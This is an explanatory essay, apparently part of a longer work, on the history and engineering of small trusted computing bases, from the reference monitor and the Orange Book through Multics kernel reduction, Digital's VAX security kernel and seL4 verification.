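# The minimal trusted computing base: small verifiable cores, large commercial operating systems and neural networks

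## What is a trusted computing base, and why should it be small?

A trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a computer system to be secure. Anything outside it can crash, misbehave or be taken over by an attacker without breaking the rules that protect the system's data. On a computer that several people share, the TCB includes the processor and the core of the operating system, because they prevent users from accessing each other's files. It does not include a spreadsheet program that one of those users runs.

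The idea comes from work for the US military in the 1970s, when the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computers. The researchers concluded that nobody could vouch for a system's security unless the part that enforced it was small enough to analyse completely. American government standards adopted this conclusion in the 1980s, and some engineers who build drones, satellites and cars still follow versions of it. Most commercial operating systems were not built this way. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, counts tens of millions of lines of code in mainstream systems, compared with ten to twelve thousand in seL4, the operating-system core that Heiser's group in Sydney built on the older principles.

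### Policy, assurance and privilege

A system is secure only relative to a security policy, which states what the system must prevent. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) compares this to law, where an action is legal only under the laws of some jurisdiction. The policy also determines what belongs in the TCB. For example, a power cut doesn't violate a policy that only forbids strangers from reading the data, but if the policy requires the data to always be available, the power supply is part of the TCB.

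The National Research Council also gave a rule for deciding what belongs in the TCB. The TCB includes every component that has to work for the system to meet its policy, and everything those components depend on. For example, a login program depends on the operating system, which depends on the processor, and all the software depends on the compiler that translated it into machine code. The TCB also includes people, such as the administrator who grants permissions.

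A trusted component is one whose failure could break the security policy, whether or not it deserves to be relied on. A component that does deserve it is called trustworthy. A badly written driver in the core of an operating system is trusted but not trustworthy. Security engineers in this tradition want as few trusted components as possible, and want those few to be trustworthy.

Assurance is the evidence that a system enforces its policy. It differs from security features, such as passwords, audit logs and access lists. A vendor can ship all of these features without giving the buyer any reason to think they would withstand a competent attacker.

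Processors run software in at least two modes. In privileged mode, a program may execute any instruction, including those that halt the machine, start input and output, or change the tables that determine which memory each program can access. The hardware blocks these instructions in user mode. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in privileged mode, while ordinary programs run in user mode and call the kernel for services. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a design document from the MITRE Corporation, pointed out that if untrusted software also runs in privileged mode, it can subvert the controls and make the division into modes useless. All code that runs in privileged mode therefore belongs to the TCB, even if it has nothing to do with security.

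This is why a kernel's structure matters. A monolithic kernel, such as Linux's, runs drivers, file systems and networking together in privileged mode. A microkernel keeps only basic mechanisms in privileged mode and runs the other services as isolated user-mode programs. According to Heiser, a monolithic kernel is typically three orders of magnitude larger than a microkernel.

### The reference monitor

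The argument for keeping the trusted computing base small goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which a panel of computer security specialists prepared for the Air Force. The Air Force either ran separate computers for different classifications or cleared every user for the most highly classified data on the machine. Both were expensive, and the panel thought a secure shared system could cut the cost of operating computers with classified data by perhaps 20 to 40 percent.

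The panel worried most about malicious users with legitimate accounts. Guards and locked rooms keep out strangers, but they can't stop an authorised user from writing a program that seizes control of the operating system, so the defence against such users has to be built into the computer.

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a *subject* (a user or a running program) to use an *object* (a file, a device, another program) against a list of what that subject may do. One can picture the list as a grid with subjects down the side, objects along the top and permissions in the cells. A working implementation had to meet these requirements:

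- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

Anderson argued that the requirements depend on one another. If the checks are off while certain programs run, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. The report applied this to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, but to read or write a file the program had to call the system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. That broke the rule that checks must always run. If the supervisor was instead counted as the reference monitor, the monitor and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Anderson held that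 a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system of the day, and fifty years later it still applies to any kernel that runs its drivers in privileged mode.

Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, explained the scheme with an office where untrusted clerks handle classified papers. Clerks of each clearance share a room, and each classification has its own vault. A guard in the central hallway, who represents the reference monitor, checks every trip between rooms and vaults. If the rooms have connecting doors, clerks can bypass the guard. Whether the guard is tamper-proof and checks every trip therefore depends as much on the building as on the guard.

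The monitor therefore needs a mechanism beneath it that keeps programs in separate compartments and lets them communicate only along fixed channels. In 1981, Rushby had already proposed a kernel that does only this, called a separation kernel. It makes one computer behave like several computers joined by a few known wires. In simple systems, this may be enough on its own, since carefully arranged channels can replace the monitor. Rushby complained that earlier security kernels had put nearly every trusted function into one large, poorly structured program. In the alternative design, each resource, such as a file system or a telephone line, has its own small manager with its own checks, and engineers can verify each manager relatively independently.

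### Economy of mechanism and the Orange Book

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), turned the demand for smallness into a general design rule called economy of mechanism, which is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. They conceded that this is good advice for any program, but protection mechanisms need it more because their faults are harder to notice. Somebody complains when a payroll program adds up wrongly, but nobody notices when a program leaves open an unwanted path to a file, because ordinary use never follows that path. Finding such a fault requires reading the code line by line, which only works if there is not much of it.

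The US Department of Defense (1985) made the doctrine official in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. Under these criteria, the TCB contains all the elements responsible for supporting the security policy and isolating the protected objects, and designers must build it so that nothing outside it needs to be trusted. It should also be as simple as its functions allow because, according to the department, the more code it contains, the harder it is to be confident that it meets the reference monitor requirements under all circumstances.

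The Orange Book grades whole systems. Division D is for systems that don't qualify for a higher class. The C classes (C1 and C2) cover systems in which owners decide who may use their files. The B classes add labels, such as Secret, that users cannot override, and the demands on internal structure grow from B1 to B3. A1, the highest class, has the same features as B3 but differs in the evidence required. The developer must supply a formal model of the policy, a formal specification of the design and proofs about them. A1 requires only an informal argument that the code matches the specification.

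The requirement to minimise the TCB applied from B3 upward. Developers had to put "significant system engineering" into reducing the TCB's complexity and exclude any module that was not critical to protection. Below B3, a large TCB was acceptable. The Department of Defense wanted commercial vendors to take part, and it chose the term "trusted computing base" partly to cover systems too big or complicated to meet Anderson's requirement to be small. For a general-purpose machine, the TCB might be the entire operating system. The department also reworded his requirement from "small enough" to analyse to "sufficiently simple".

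*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines a TCB as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. A TCB of twenty million lines is close to a contradiction under this definition, but merely a bad TCB under the Orange Book's looser one, which is more useful for discussing real products.

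Lampson and colleagues also showed how small the trusted part of a complicated job can be. Deciding whether to grant a request on a network may mean searching databases and contacting distant servers, but once the information is gathered, a very simple algorithm can check that it justifies granting access. Only that checker and the cryptography have to be in the TCB. The servers that store digitally signed messages do not, because a forged message will fail the check. An untrusted component that fails may still cause the system to refuse access that it should have granted, but not to grant access that it should have refused. Lampson and colleagues called this property "fail-secure". Keeping a component out of the TCB therefore protects secrets and integrity better than it protects availability.

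### Why testing is not enough

The case for a small TCB begins with the weakness of testing. In the early 1970s, "tiger teams" of specialists broke into systems to show that it could be done, and Anderson noted that none of the known efforts had failed. If a team had failed, nobody could have concluded that the system was secure, only that its state was unknown. *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems* (Tinto, 1992) describes a cycle in which testers find holes, the vendor patches them, and the next round of tests finds more. A round that finds nothing may reflect the quality of the system or just the limits of the testers' skill and stamina.

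Security is difficult to establish because it is what Saltzer and Schroeder called a negative requirement. The designer has to prevent *all* unauthorised use, which means anticipating every possible threat, while a test examines only one case. Testing every case is impractical even for tiny programs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

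Analysis can cover every case because it reasons about the code instead of sampling its behaviour. The strongest kind is formal verification, which is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a program meets a written specification. If the proof holds, no input can make the program depart from the specification. No amount of testing can provide this guarantee, though it is only as good as the specification and the proof's assumptions.

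Analysing a system takes a lot of work, and the work grows faster than the size of the system. So the designer puts everything that security depends on into a small part, isolates it from the rest, analyses only that part, but completely, and assumes that the rest is hostile. The National Research Council used a lift as an example. The controls that schedule several lifts and answer calls from different floors may be very complex. The safety brake only has to stop the car if it exceeds a fixed speed, and it depends on nothing else, so engineers who want to know whether the lift can fall need only study the brake.

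In the same way, purchasing staff can prepare orders in a large, unreliable word processor if a simple trusted program shows the finished order and asks for confirmation before it goes out.

The argument would fail if the security-critical part of a useful system could not be made small. The lift is a favourable case because its safety property can be stated in a sentence and a crude device, the brake, can enforce it. The argument so far does not show that every system has an equivalent device.

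### The arithmetic of faults and effort

Suppose that a commercial kernel has 26 million lines of code, with 0.5 faults in every thousand lines. It then holds about 13,000 faults, while a kernel of 9,000 lines with the same fault rate holds about 5. The assumed rate is optimistic. Heiser uses a rule of thumb of 1 to 3 faults per thousand lines, which would give the large kernel at least 26,000.

Most faults are not security holes. Heiser puts the number of critical exploits on record for Linux at about 10 a year, compared with 13,000 faults. But an attacker needs only one, so a kernel with 5 faults is not obviously much safer than one with 13,000. Heiser notes that even small commercial kernels have had critical vulnerabilities, citing the microkernel-based systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. The real benefit of a 9,000-line kernel is that it is feasible to remove all 5 faults.

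seL4 is the main evidence that this is possible. It was the first kernel for which anyone proved that the implementation matches its specification. The proof covered about 8,500 lines of C, ran to 200,000 lines of proof script and took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. (Heiser had earlier given the figure as about 12 person-years, in microkerneldude's *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), a blog post that mainly reports a study of critical Linux vulnerabilities.) That is more than twenty lines of proof for each line of code. The proofs have since grown to over a million lines, as the team has covered more properties and more processors.

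Heiser states that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. One way to see why is to think of a kernel as a set of operations and a set of conditions that must always hold, such as "no two programs own the same page of memory". The proof must show that every operation preserves every condition. Doubling the size of the kernel roughly doubles both sets, so there are about four times as many facts to prove.

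The table applies this to the two kernels, starting from 12 person-years for the small one.

| | 9,000 lines | 26 million lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults at 0.5 per thousand lines | about 5 | about 13,000 |
| Faults at 1 to 3 per thousand lines | 9 to 27 | 26,000 to 78,000 |
| Proof effort if it grows in proportion to size | 12 person-years | about 35,000 person-years |
| Proof effort if it grows as the square of size | 12 person-years | about 100 million person-years |

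The bottom right-hand figure is not reliable as a literal estimate, since it extrapolates a rule from small systems by a factor of nearly three thousand. It also depends heavily on the assumption that effort grows with the square of size. If effort grew only in proportion to size, verification would take 35,000 person-years and cost $7 billion, at a round $200,000 per person-year. Heiser's microkerneldude post values the developer time already invested in Linux at tens of billions of dollars, so verifying it would then be a huge project, but not an absurd one. The square law makes it, in the post's phrase, "completely out of the question".

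Under the square law, dividing a program into parts also reduces the total effort of checking it. If checking *n* lines takes effort proportional to *n*², each of *k* equal parts takes (*n*/*k*)², and all of them together take *k* × (*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*. Dividing the 26-million-line kernel into a thousand parts would therefore reduce the effort from 100 million person-years to about 100,000.

The parts must be independent, however, so that an engineer can check one while assuming nothing about the code inside the others. Dividing the source code into separate files does not achieve this. In a monolithic kernel, every driver can write to the memory of every other component, so the analyst has to treat the whole kernel as one part. Only enforced isolation makes *k* larger than one. Heiser also points out that the specifications of *k* modules are usually longer in total than the specification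 of the undivided program, because they must describe the connections between modules. He adds that a minimal kernel can hardly be divided, since its few functions depend closely on each other, so the saving comes from dividing the layers above it.

Splitting the system does not remove any of the 13,000 faults either, but it puts most of them in compartments from which they can do less damage.

### Flaws that someone plants

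Size matters for sabotage as well as accidents, as an experiment on Multics showed. Multics was a shared operating system from MIT and Honeywell, with security among its goals from the start. The Air Force published an evaluation of it in 1974. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell recalled that they and their colleagues searched for existing holes and also tried to plant a trap door, to see whether quality control would catch it. A trap door is hidden code that lets anyone who knows about it get past the checks.

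Quality control did not catch the trap door. The team inserted it into the development system at MIT, in the routine that sets which privilege levels may use a piece of memory. Honeywell then distributed it with the software, and the team confirmed that it had reached the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon. Although the published evaluation contained a hint, nobody found the trap door until roughly a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during an intensive security audit at General Motors. The team had left it harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous.

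A planted flaw is harder to find by testing than an accidental one, because its author can make it respond only to a secret key that no tester will ever type, as Karger and Schell did with an earlier trap door. The defender therefore has to read all the code to find a few hidden instructions. In 1973 the Multics supervisor was about 628 kilobytes, which people at the time thought very large but which is small by present standards.

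Skilled people at two organisations overlooked a deliberate flaw in what was then the most secure operating system on the market, though this one case does not prove that auditors would have found the same trap door in a smaller system. The evaluators concluded that the Air Force should restructure Multics around a small verifiable kernel before exposing it to determined attackers, and the Multics Kernel Design Project set out to do so.

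The evaluation also raised a worse possibility, that a trap door could be hidden in the compiler. The compiler would insert it into the operating system during translation, and into each new version of the compiler. Nobody reading the source code of either program would see anything wrong. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a compiler and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. The seL4 team has dealt with the problem by separately proving that the machine code behaves as the verified C code should, so a faulty or malicious compiler cannot go unnoticed.

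### What line counts leave out

Source lines of code (SLOC) are the usual measure of a TCB, for want of a better one, but the count leaves out several things that matter.

The width of the interface also matters, meaning how many ways outside programs can call the trusted part and what they can learn from its behaviour. Rushby gave an example using the office with the guard. Suppose the Unclassified vault holds 26 folders of different sizes, and a filing clerk inside fetches them on request and keeps an index. A Secret-level clerk is allowed to read unclassified folders, so the guard lets the clerk in. The clerk asks for the 5th smallest folder, and on later trips for the 14th, the 9th, the 7th, the 13th and the 1st. Read as positions in the alphabet, these numbers spell ENIGMA, so the filing clerk now knows that word even though the guard enforced every rule correctly. Security engineers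 call this a covert channel, and shortening the guard's rulebook would not close it.

A proof about software also leaves out the hardware, assuming that the processor does what its manual describes. Heiser says "all bets are off" if it does not, or if someone makes it misbehave, as in the Rowhammer attack, where rapid repeated access to one row of memory alters neighbouring rows. The proofs leave out timing too, so they cannot rule out that a program leaks secrets through how long its operations take. The current verification covers seL4 only on a single processor core.

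A program can also match its specification and still fail to do what people expect. The National Research Council described a traffic light whose specification forbids green in two conflicting directions at once. A light that stays red in every direction forever meets this specification, but drivers will lose patience and start to ignore it, and then cars will collide. The seL4 team partly closed the gap between specification and expectations by proving that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability in precisely defined senses. No proof can close it completely, because people's expectations of a system are informal and unwritten.

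Configuration can also be larger than code. SELinux is an addition to Linux from the US National Security Agency that enforces mandatory access rules. Karger and Schell estimated that the SELinux module and its example policy were together more than two and a half times the size of the whole 1973 Multics kernel, without counting Linux itself. An error in such a policy can expose a file to the wrong people, just as an error in the kernel can.

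These omissions affect how we can describe a verified kernel. Heiser writes that verification takes the kernel "out of the TCB", since users need to trust only the mathematics, the assumptions and the hardware. The proof does give very good reason to think the kernel is trustworthy, but the system's security still depends on it, so by the usual definition it stays in the TCB.

### Less trusted code or less privilege

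People often confuse minimising trusted code with the more familiar principle of least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles. Students still learn least privilege in their wording, as in Levchenko's (2017) lecture slides, *Principles*: every program and every user should operate with the least set of privileges necessary for the job. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder also linked it to auditing, since when fewer programs have a given privilege, there are fewer to examine if somebody misuses it.

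Daniel J. Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, came to think that the advice to reduce privilege had misled him. In a 2007 paper looking back on ten years of qmail, he argued that reducing privilege may limit the harm from some security holes but almost never removes the holes, and that it is not the same as reducing the amount of trusted code.

A program can lose privileges and still be in the TCB. If an administrator moves a program that displays email attachments to an account that cannot alter system files, an attacker who takes it over can do less harm. But the program still sees every attachment that the user opens. If the policy is that strangers must not read the user's mail, a hole in the program still breaks that policy, so every line still needs an audit.

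A picture decoder can stay outside the TCB if it receives the bytes of one image, returns the pixels, and can reach nothing else on the machine. An attacker who sent the image already chose what it would show, so taking over the decoder only gives them control of pixels they could already choose. However many bugs the decoder has, they don't endanger the user's mail as long as the kernel keeps the decoder isolated.

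## How small can the trusted core of a full operating system be?

In 1974 a group at MIT set out to learn how much of Multics, a working operating system, they could move out of its trusted computing base. The Air Force's evaluators wanted the Multics supervisor (the older word for a kernel) rebuilt around something small enough to verify. Honeywell, the Air Force and ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, paid for the work. *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) lists the code the group proposed to remove, how many lines each removal would save and what users would lose.

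The existing system was hard to audit for two reasons. An auditor would have to understand every line of the trusted code, which perhaps a hundred or more programmers had worked on. There was also no simple statement of what the security controls should achieve, so the auditor would not know what counted as a mistake. The project adopted a model of military classification from the MITRE Corporation as that statement, and the MIT group worked on the code.

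### Two counts of the same system

Multics arranges privileges in nested rings, and code in ring 0, the innermost, can examine or change anything on the machine. The group defined the kernel as every program that implements or affects access control, wherever it runs. They therefore added 10,000 lines for the Answering Service to the estimated 44,000 in ring 0, for a total of 54,000. The Answering Service ran outside ring 0 but checked passwords, started a process (a running program) for each user who logged in, and kept the accounts.

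When Douglas Wells recounted for a later part of the same report, he got 101,623. He counted source statements directly, whereas the first count had inferred the number of lines from the length of the compiled programs. The change in method matters little, because growth alone explains the rise in ring 0. Measured in machine words, the code there had grown by 48 percent since 1974, and 44,000 lines plus 48 percent is about 65,000, slightly more than the 61,848 that Wells found. During the three years in which one group looked for code to remove from the kernel, other developers had added the military labels, a new storage system, a program that repairs damaged directories, and many more facilities for debugging and measuring performance.

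The rest of the difference comes from a wider definition of what to count. Wells found about 39,800 trusted lines outside ring 0, including 13,000 in the Answering Service. (He remembered the Answering Service as 13,000 lines in the first count too, which is why he gives the old total as 57,000.) Most of the remaining 27,000 belonged to programs that the first count had left out, such as the backup service. Backup is trusted because a fault in it could restore a secret file with the wrong label. The new total is still low, because the login and backup programs called many general-purpose utilities, and Wells left out those that a programmer could replace with fewer than about ten lines. Including them would have added another 20,000 lines.

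Three defensible figures for the size of one system's trusted part are 54,000, 101,623 and about 120,000, and the largest is more than twice the smallest. Comparisons of trusted computing base sizes across projects should allow for at least that much uncertainty.

### Code that did not need to be there

The dynamic linker was the first component removed from ring 0 of Multics. When a program referred to another program by name, the linker looked up the name while the program was running and replaced it with the number of the right piece of memory. This plays no part in protecting one user from another, and the linker was in ring 0 for efficiency or tradition. Keeping it there was also dangerous, because it read tables inside users' program files. A user could fill those tables with nonsense, by accident or on purpose, and make the fully privileged linker malfunction. Checking the tables properly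 would have added more code to ring 0.

Philippe Janson, a graduate student, moved the linker out of the kernel, so that it ran with only the privileges of the user whose program it was linking and could not subvert the system's protection if it malfunctioned. The move removed 2,000 lines, or 4 percent of the kernel, and 11 percent of the 157 entry points through which users' programs could call it. At each entry point, the kernel had to check what a possibly hostile program had passed to it. When the group reviewed the known security holes in Multics, most fell into a few categories, one of which was careless checking of this kind. The linker ran somewhat slower outside the kernel, for reasons that Schroeder and colleagues thought could be fixed, and users could now substitute a linker of their own.

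Name handling was harder to extract from the kernel. Multics keeps files in a tree of directories, and each file and directory has an access control list of the people who may use it. Whether a user may open a file depends only on that file's list, so a user may be allowed to read a file inside directories they may not look into. The old kernel followed the whole path itself and returned only "file found" or "no access", so a refusal did not reveal whether the file existed.

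The group wanted the kernel only to look up one name in one directory at a time and leave the rest of the path to an ordinary program. But if the kernel reported whether each name existed, a user could discover the names in a forbidden directory by guessing them. In Richard Bratt's solution, when a program looks up a name in a directory its user may not read, the kernel always returns an identifier, whether or not the name exists. If the program presents a fictitious identifier as the next directory to search, the kernel accepts that too. The user gets either the file or a refusal only at the end of the path, and a refusal does not show which of the identifiers were real. Schroeder and colleagues called this "elegant, if unsatisfying". The change removed only 1,000 lines from the kernel, but the code that moved out shrank to a quarter of its former size, because most of its complexity had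 come from running inside the kernel.

The largest single reduction in trusted code came from the Answering Service, where fewer than 1,000 of the original 10,000 lines had to be trusted. The rest handled communication with users and bookkeeping. The trial version ran about 3 percent slower than the original.

Some of the other savings are less convincing. The group estimated that it could cut the 54,000 lines counted in 1974 to 26,000, but 8,000 of the 28,000 lines saved would come from translating assembly language into PL/I, a higher-level language. In the group's experiments, this translation slightly more than halved the number of source lines but somewhat more than doubled the number of machine instructions. It probably makes the code easier for people to read, but the machine runs more trusted instructions.

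### Untangling what remained

Engineers could not check the remaining code one part at a time, because the parts depended on each other. The paging code, which moves pages of memory to and from disk, needed the scheduler so that another program could use the processor while a page was being moved. The scheduler kept its records of idle programs in paged memory, so it needed the paging code to fetch them, and neither part could be proved correct before the other.

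David Reed broke this circular dependency by splitting the scheduler in two. The bottom layer handles a small, fixed number of processes and keeps their records permanently in main memory, so it never needs the paging code. The paging code runs on top of that layer, and above it runs a second scheduler that can manage any number of users' processes. Janson and Reed worked out a design for the file system, memory and scheduling without circular dependencies. The design did not make the kernel much shorter. The group had hoped that redesigning the memory manager would eliminate a lot of code, but it mainly eliminated paths between pieces of code that all had to stay.

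Features that users barely noticed could also complicate the kernel. Multics charged for disk space but not for pages that contained only zeros, so programmers created files at the largest size they might ever need and paid only for the part they used. The code that removed pages from memory therefore had to search them for zeros, though it otherwise had no reason to read anyone's data. Reading an empty page could also change the accounts, so a program with read-only permission could cause a record to change elsewhere, possibly across a security boundary. A small change to the charging rules would have made the kernel simpler and safer.

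### Three smaller kernels

Wells then estimated how much carrying out all the proposals would shrink the 101,623-line kernel, and grouped the proposals by how much users would notice each change.

| Version | Lines | Share of the 1977 kernel | What users would lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Multics, June 1977 | 101,623 | 100% | |
| First reduction | 61,075 | 60% | almost nothing |
| Second reduction | 44,439 | 44% | append-only directories |
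| Third reduction | about 38,000 | 37% | certified access control lists |

The first reduction would have taken about a year. A third of it was 8,100 lines of obsolete code, much of it there so that old programs would still run, and 5,900 lines of PL/I support routines that the kernel itself never used. The largest item, at 14,700 lines, was the Answering Service and the network code that was trusted only because the Answering Service relied on it.

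The second reduction required more rebuilding, and Wells had trial versions of only some of it. Terminals and networks could share one set of routines for queueing data, which might save 6,000 lines. Moving the control of printers, tapes and terminals to a separate small computer would save about 3,000, but that computer would need its own kernel of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 lines, so part of the trusted code would only move to another machine. The old kernel had a separate entry point for reading or setting almost every attribute of a file. Merging these into a few general ones would cause the only change users noticed, the loss of a seldom-used kind of directory to which a person could add files without being able to see what was already there.

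The third reduction differs from the others because it changes which rules the kernel enforces. Multics enforced both the military labels and the access control lists that users set for themselves. Wells proposed that the kernel enforce only the labels. Most of the code that managed directories and their lists could then move out of the kernel, removing 4,000 lines, as could most of the code that repaired directories, removing another 2,400.

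The lists would still work, but nobody would have certified them. Labels can also separate people into categories within a level, but Multics had fewer than 72 categories. On a machine with more than 72 registered users, at least two would have to share a category, and a bug in the uncertified code could let one of them read the other's files.

About 64 percent of the total saving came from the first reduction, which took almost nothing away from users. Another 26 percent meant losing one obscure feature. The last 10 percent came from narrowing the security policy so that the kernel no longer had to guarantee access control lists. The policy determines what belongs in the trusted computing base, so a site that still relied on those lists to keep its users apart would have to count the directory code as trusted, wherever it ran. For that site, the 38,000-line kernel would be no improvement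 on the 44,439-line one.

Removing functions did not always shrink the kernel much. The group estimated that turning Multics into a pure file server, on which nobody could run programs, would shrink the kernel by at most another 15 to 25 percent, because most of the functions a file server doesn't need had already been moved out of the kernel.

Schroeder and colleagues regarded 38,000 lines as an upper bound, because they expected that designers who started afresh with the same functions would need fewer. Projects then under way to build a security kernel for Unix on the PDP-11, a much smaller computer, suggested a lower bound of about 4,000 lines for "less ambitious functions". They told future designers to expect a size between the two.

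No one built the full Multics kernel. The Air Force suspended the project in October 1976, when the labels were in use, the experiments were finished and most of the formal specifications were written. The remaining work was to prove that the specifications met the security model, rewrite the supervisor and certify the result. Wells estimated that the rewriting would take about 190 person-months, or eight people for two years. The group built working versions without the linker, the name handling and most of the Answering Service, so those savings are well founded. The totals in the table are estimates, and the third is the roughest.

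### A kernel that imitates a computer

Digital Equipment Corporation, the maker of the VAX minicomputers, came closer to a finished product. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) describes a kernel that Digital designed for class A1, the highest in the Orange Book. It ran well enough that, on a typical day, about 40 engineers and managers used it on a single machine to develop the kernel itself.

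Digital's customers already owned a lot of software for VMS, the company's main operating system, and the new kernel had to run it. The usual design at the time put an emulator on top of a small security kernel to translate VMS programs' requests into requests to the kernel. Digital considered this design but rejected it, because writing the emulator would have cost about as much as writing VMS had, and its developers would have had to reproduce every later change to VMS in it, all for the few customers who wanted an A1 system. Digital could not replace ordinary VMS with the secure version, which would be slower and probably subject to export controls. Demand for Unix was also growing, and supporting it would have required a second emulator.

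The designers chose to imitate the hardware with a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several complete ones, each able to run an ordinary operating system. The instructions of a VAX processor are far simpler to describe than the services of VMS, and they seldom change. A kernel that reproduced those instructions could run both VMS and ULTRIX-32, Digital's version of Unix, with relatively few modifications to either.

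This choice also made the security policy coarser. The kernel controlled access by whole virtual machines to whole virtual disks, and did not distinguish the files and users inside them. An attacker could take over the copy of VMS in one virtual machine without endangering the kernel, and could then at worst affect other virtual machines that shared a disk with it. But only VMS protected two people using the same virtual machine from each other. The third Multics reduction had made a similar trade-off, with strong protection between compartments and weaker protection inside them.

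Karger and colleagues left out a number of features to limit the kernel's complexity:

- The monitor could not run inside one of its own virtual machines, which would have helped its developers but few customers.
- One virtual machine could not be used to debug another.
- The kernel did not move memory to disk when it ran short. Each virtual machine got a fixed amount of real memory, which limited how many could be active at once.
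- The kernel's own files had a fixed size and sat in a single list without directories.

They also moved the typing and editing of administrators' commands into untrusted code. An administrator typed a command in VMS, using its editing features, and VMS passed the command to the kernel. The administrator then pressed a key that no untrusted program could intercept, and the kernel displayed what it was about to do and asked for confirmation. A corrupted copy of VMS could garble the command, but the administrator would see the garbled version before deciding whether to approve it.

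The VAX kernel contained 48,785 executable statements, not counting declarations, comments or blank lines. That is more than Wells's second version of Multics, which had its own files and directories. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but the VAX kernel was clearly much larger than the 4,000-line Unix kernels. The virtual processor took up only a tenth of it, at 4,873 statements. The largest layer, with 7,206, handled logins and trusted commands, and other layers handled scheduling, device drivers, printers, terminals, disk volumes and audit records. About 9,200 statements were for starting the machine and for library routines. Much of the bulk came from features that any computer shared by dozens of people has to provide. A research prototype can omit some of them. For example, the first version of the VAX kernel had no auditing and no tools for system managers.

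In the late 1970s, the System Development Corporation added a security kernel to VM/370, IBM's virtual machine monitor, and kept much of the original IBM code in untrusted programs between the kernel and the virtual machines. This kernel was smaller than Digital's, but many operations had to pass through an untrusted program and then the kernel, which slowed the system. It ran at 10 to 50 percent of the speed of ordinary VM/370, while Digital's ran at 30 to 90 percent of the speed of ordinary VMS. Karger and colleagues warned that these figures are hard to compare because nobody had tuned the IBM-based system, but they thought the extra speed of Digital's system justified its extra trusted code.

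The A1 rating also gave less assurance than a modern proof such as seL4's. Digital's engineers were writing about 12,400 lines of formal specification and proving that it obeyed the security policy. They connected the specification to the code only by informal argument, and acknowledged that bugs might remain in the implementation. Government evaluators were still analysing the design in February 1990, and Digital never sold the kernel.

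### Programs that must break the rules

A small kernel can enforce a simple rule, but users sometimes need exceptions to it. Most of these projects took their rule from the MITRE model, which prevents information from flowing to a lower classification. A program may read only at its own classification or below, so someone cleared for Secret cannot read Top Secret files. It may write only at its own classification or above, so a program that has read Secret files cannot copy them into an Unclassified one.

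An office cannot always follow that rule, because officials declassify documents and a backup program has to read and restore files at every level. Designers therefore exempted certain programs from the rule and called them trusted processes, or trusted subjects. These often ran outside the kernel, but the security of the whole system still depended on them. In *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a history of military computer security, MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) write that covert channels and the need for trusted processes made formal analysis more complicated than it first appeared.

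*The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, which Walker wrote in 1980 while at the Department of Defense, describes the Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS). MITRE and the University of California, Los Angeles, each began a prototype of a secure Unix in 1976, and the department then hired Ford Aerospace to build KSOS, a production-quality version for the PDP-11/70. KSOS ran a Unix emulator on top of a security kernel, a structure that Digital rejected for VMS. The emulator did not enforce the security policy, so existing Unix programs could run on a system whose trusted part was small.

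One of the first planned uses of KSOS was the Guard, a computer placed between two databases with different classifications. Users of the lower database could query the higher one through the Guard. Because the answers might contain secrets, a clerk or a program on the Guard removed the sensitive parts. A security officer then read what was left and decided how to classify it. If the officer judged it fit for the lower system, the Guard sent it there.

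That last step is the downward flow that the rule exists to prevent. The part of the system that carries the answer across needs permission to break the rule, and a proof that the kernel always enforces the rule doesn't cover that part. If it sent a different text from the one the officer had approved, secrets would leak even though the kernel worked perfectly. The officer belongs to the trusted computing base too. Because the Guard existed to make such exceptions, the size of the KSOS kernel alone was not a good measure of how much the Guard's users had to trust.

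The exempt part can be large. In Multics, 39 percent of the 101,623 lines that Wells counted ran outside ring 0. Even after Janson moved the linker out of ring 0, auditors would still have had to trust it, because the trusted login and backup programs used it. Wells could subtract it from the total only by assuming that the essential parts of those programs would move into ring 0, where all code was linked in advance.

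Digital did much the same and kept all its trusted processes inside the kernel, where the formal specification covered them. This put all the trusted code in one place, where it could be counted together, but did not reduce the amount of it.

Wells's plan for backups shows that an exception can sometimes be made unnecessary. If the kernel encrypted each file before passing it to the programs that write the tapes, those programs would not need to be trusted with secrets. The encryption and a way for security officers to inspect the tapes would add about 1,000 lines, but the kernel would still be 2,300 lines shorter overall. The plan depends on nobody breaking the cipher, and a faulty program could still lose the tapes.

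Such a trick does not work for declassification, because the recipient has to be able to read the result. Digital's kernel normally required a person to inspect the text first, but a malicious program might hide a secret in a harmless-looking document using invisible characters. The kernel therefore rejected any inspected file that contained anything except printing characters, spaces and page breaks. It also rejected any file in which a line ended with a space, because a reader cannot see a space there.

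## Why did the trusted code in Unix and Windows grow so large?

The developers of Unix and later Windows were adding code to their kernels while the Multics and VAX engineers were removing it from theirs. A single all-powerful administrator account was simple to build, code ran faster in the kernel, new hardware needed drivers, and customers expected their old programs to keep working. Few buyers pressed for less trusted code, and high-assurance systems sold badly or, like Digital's VAX kernel, not at all.

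### Root and setuid programs

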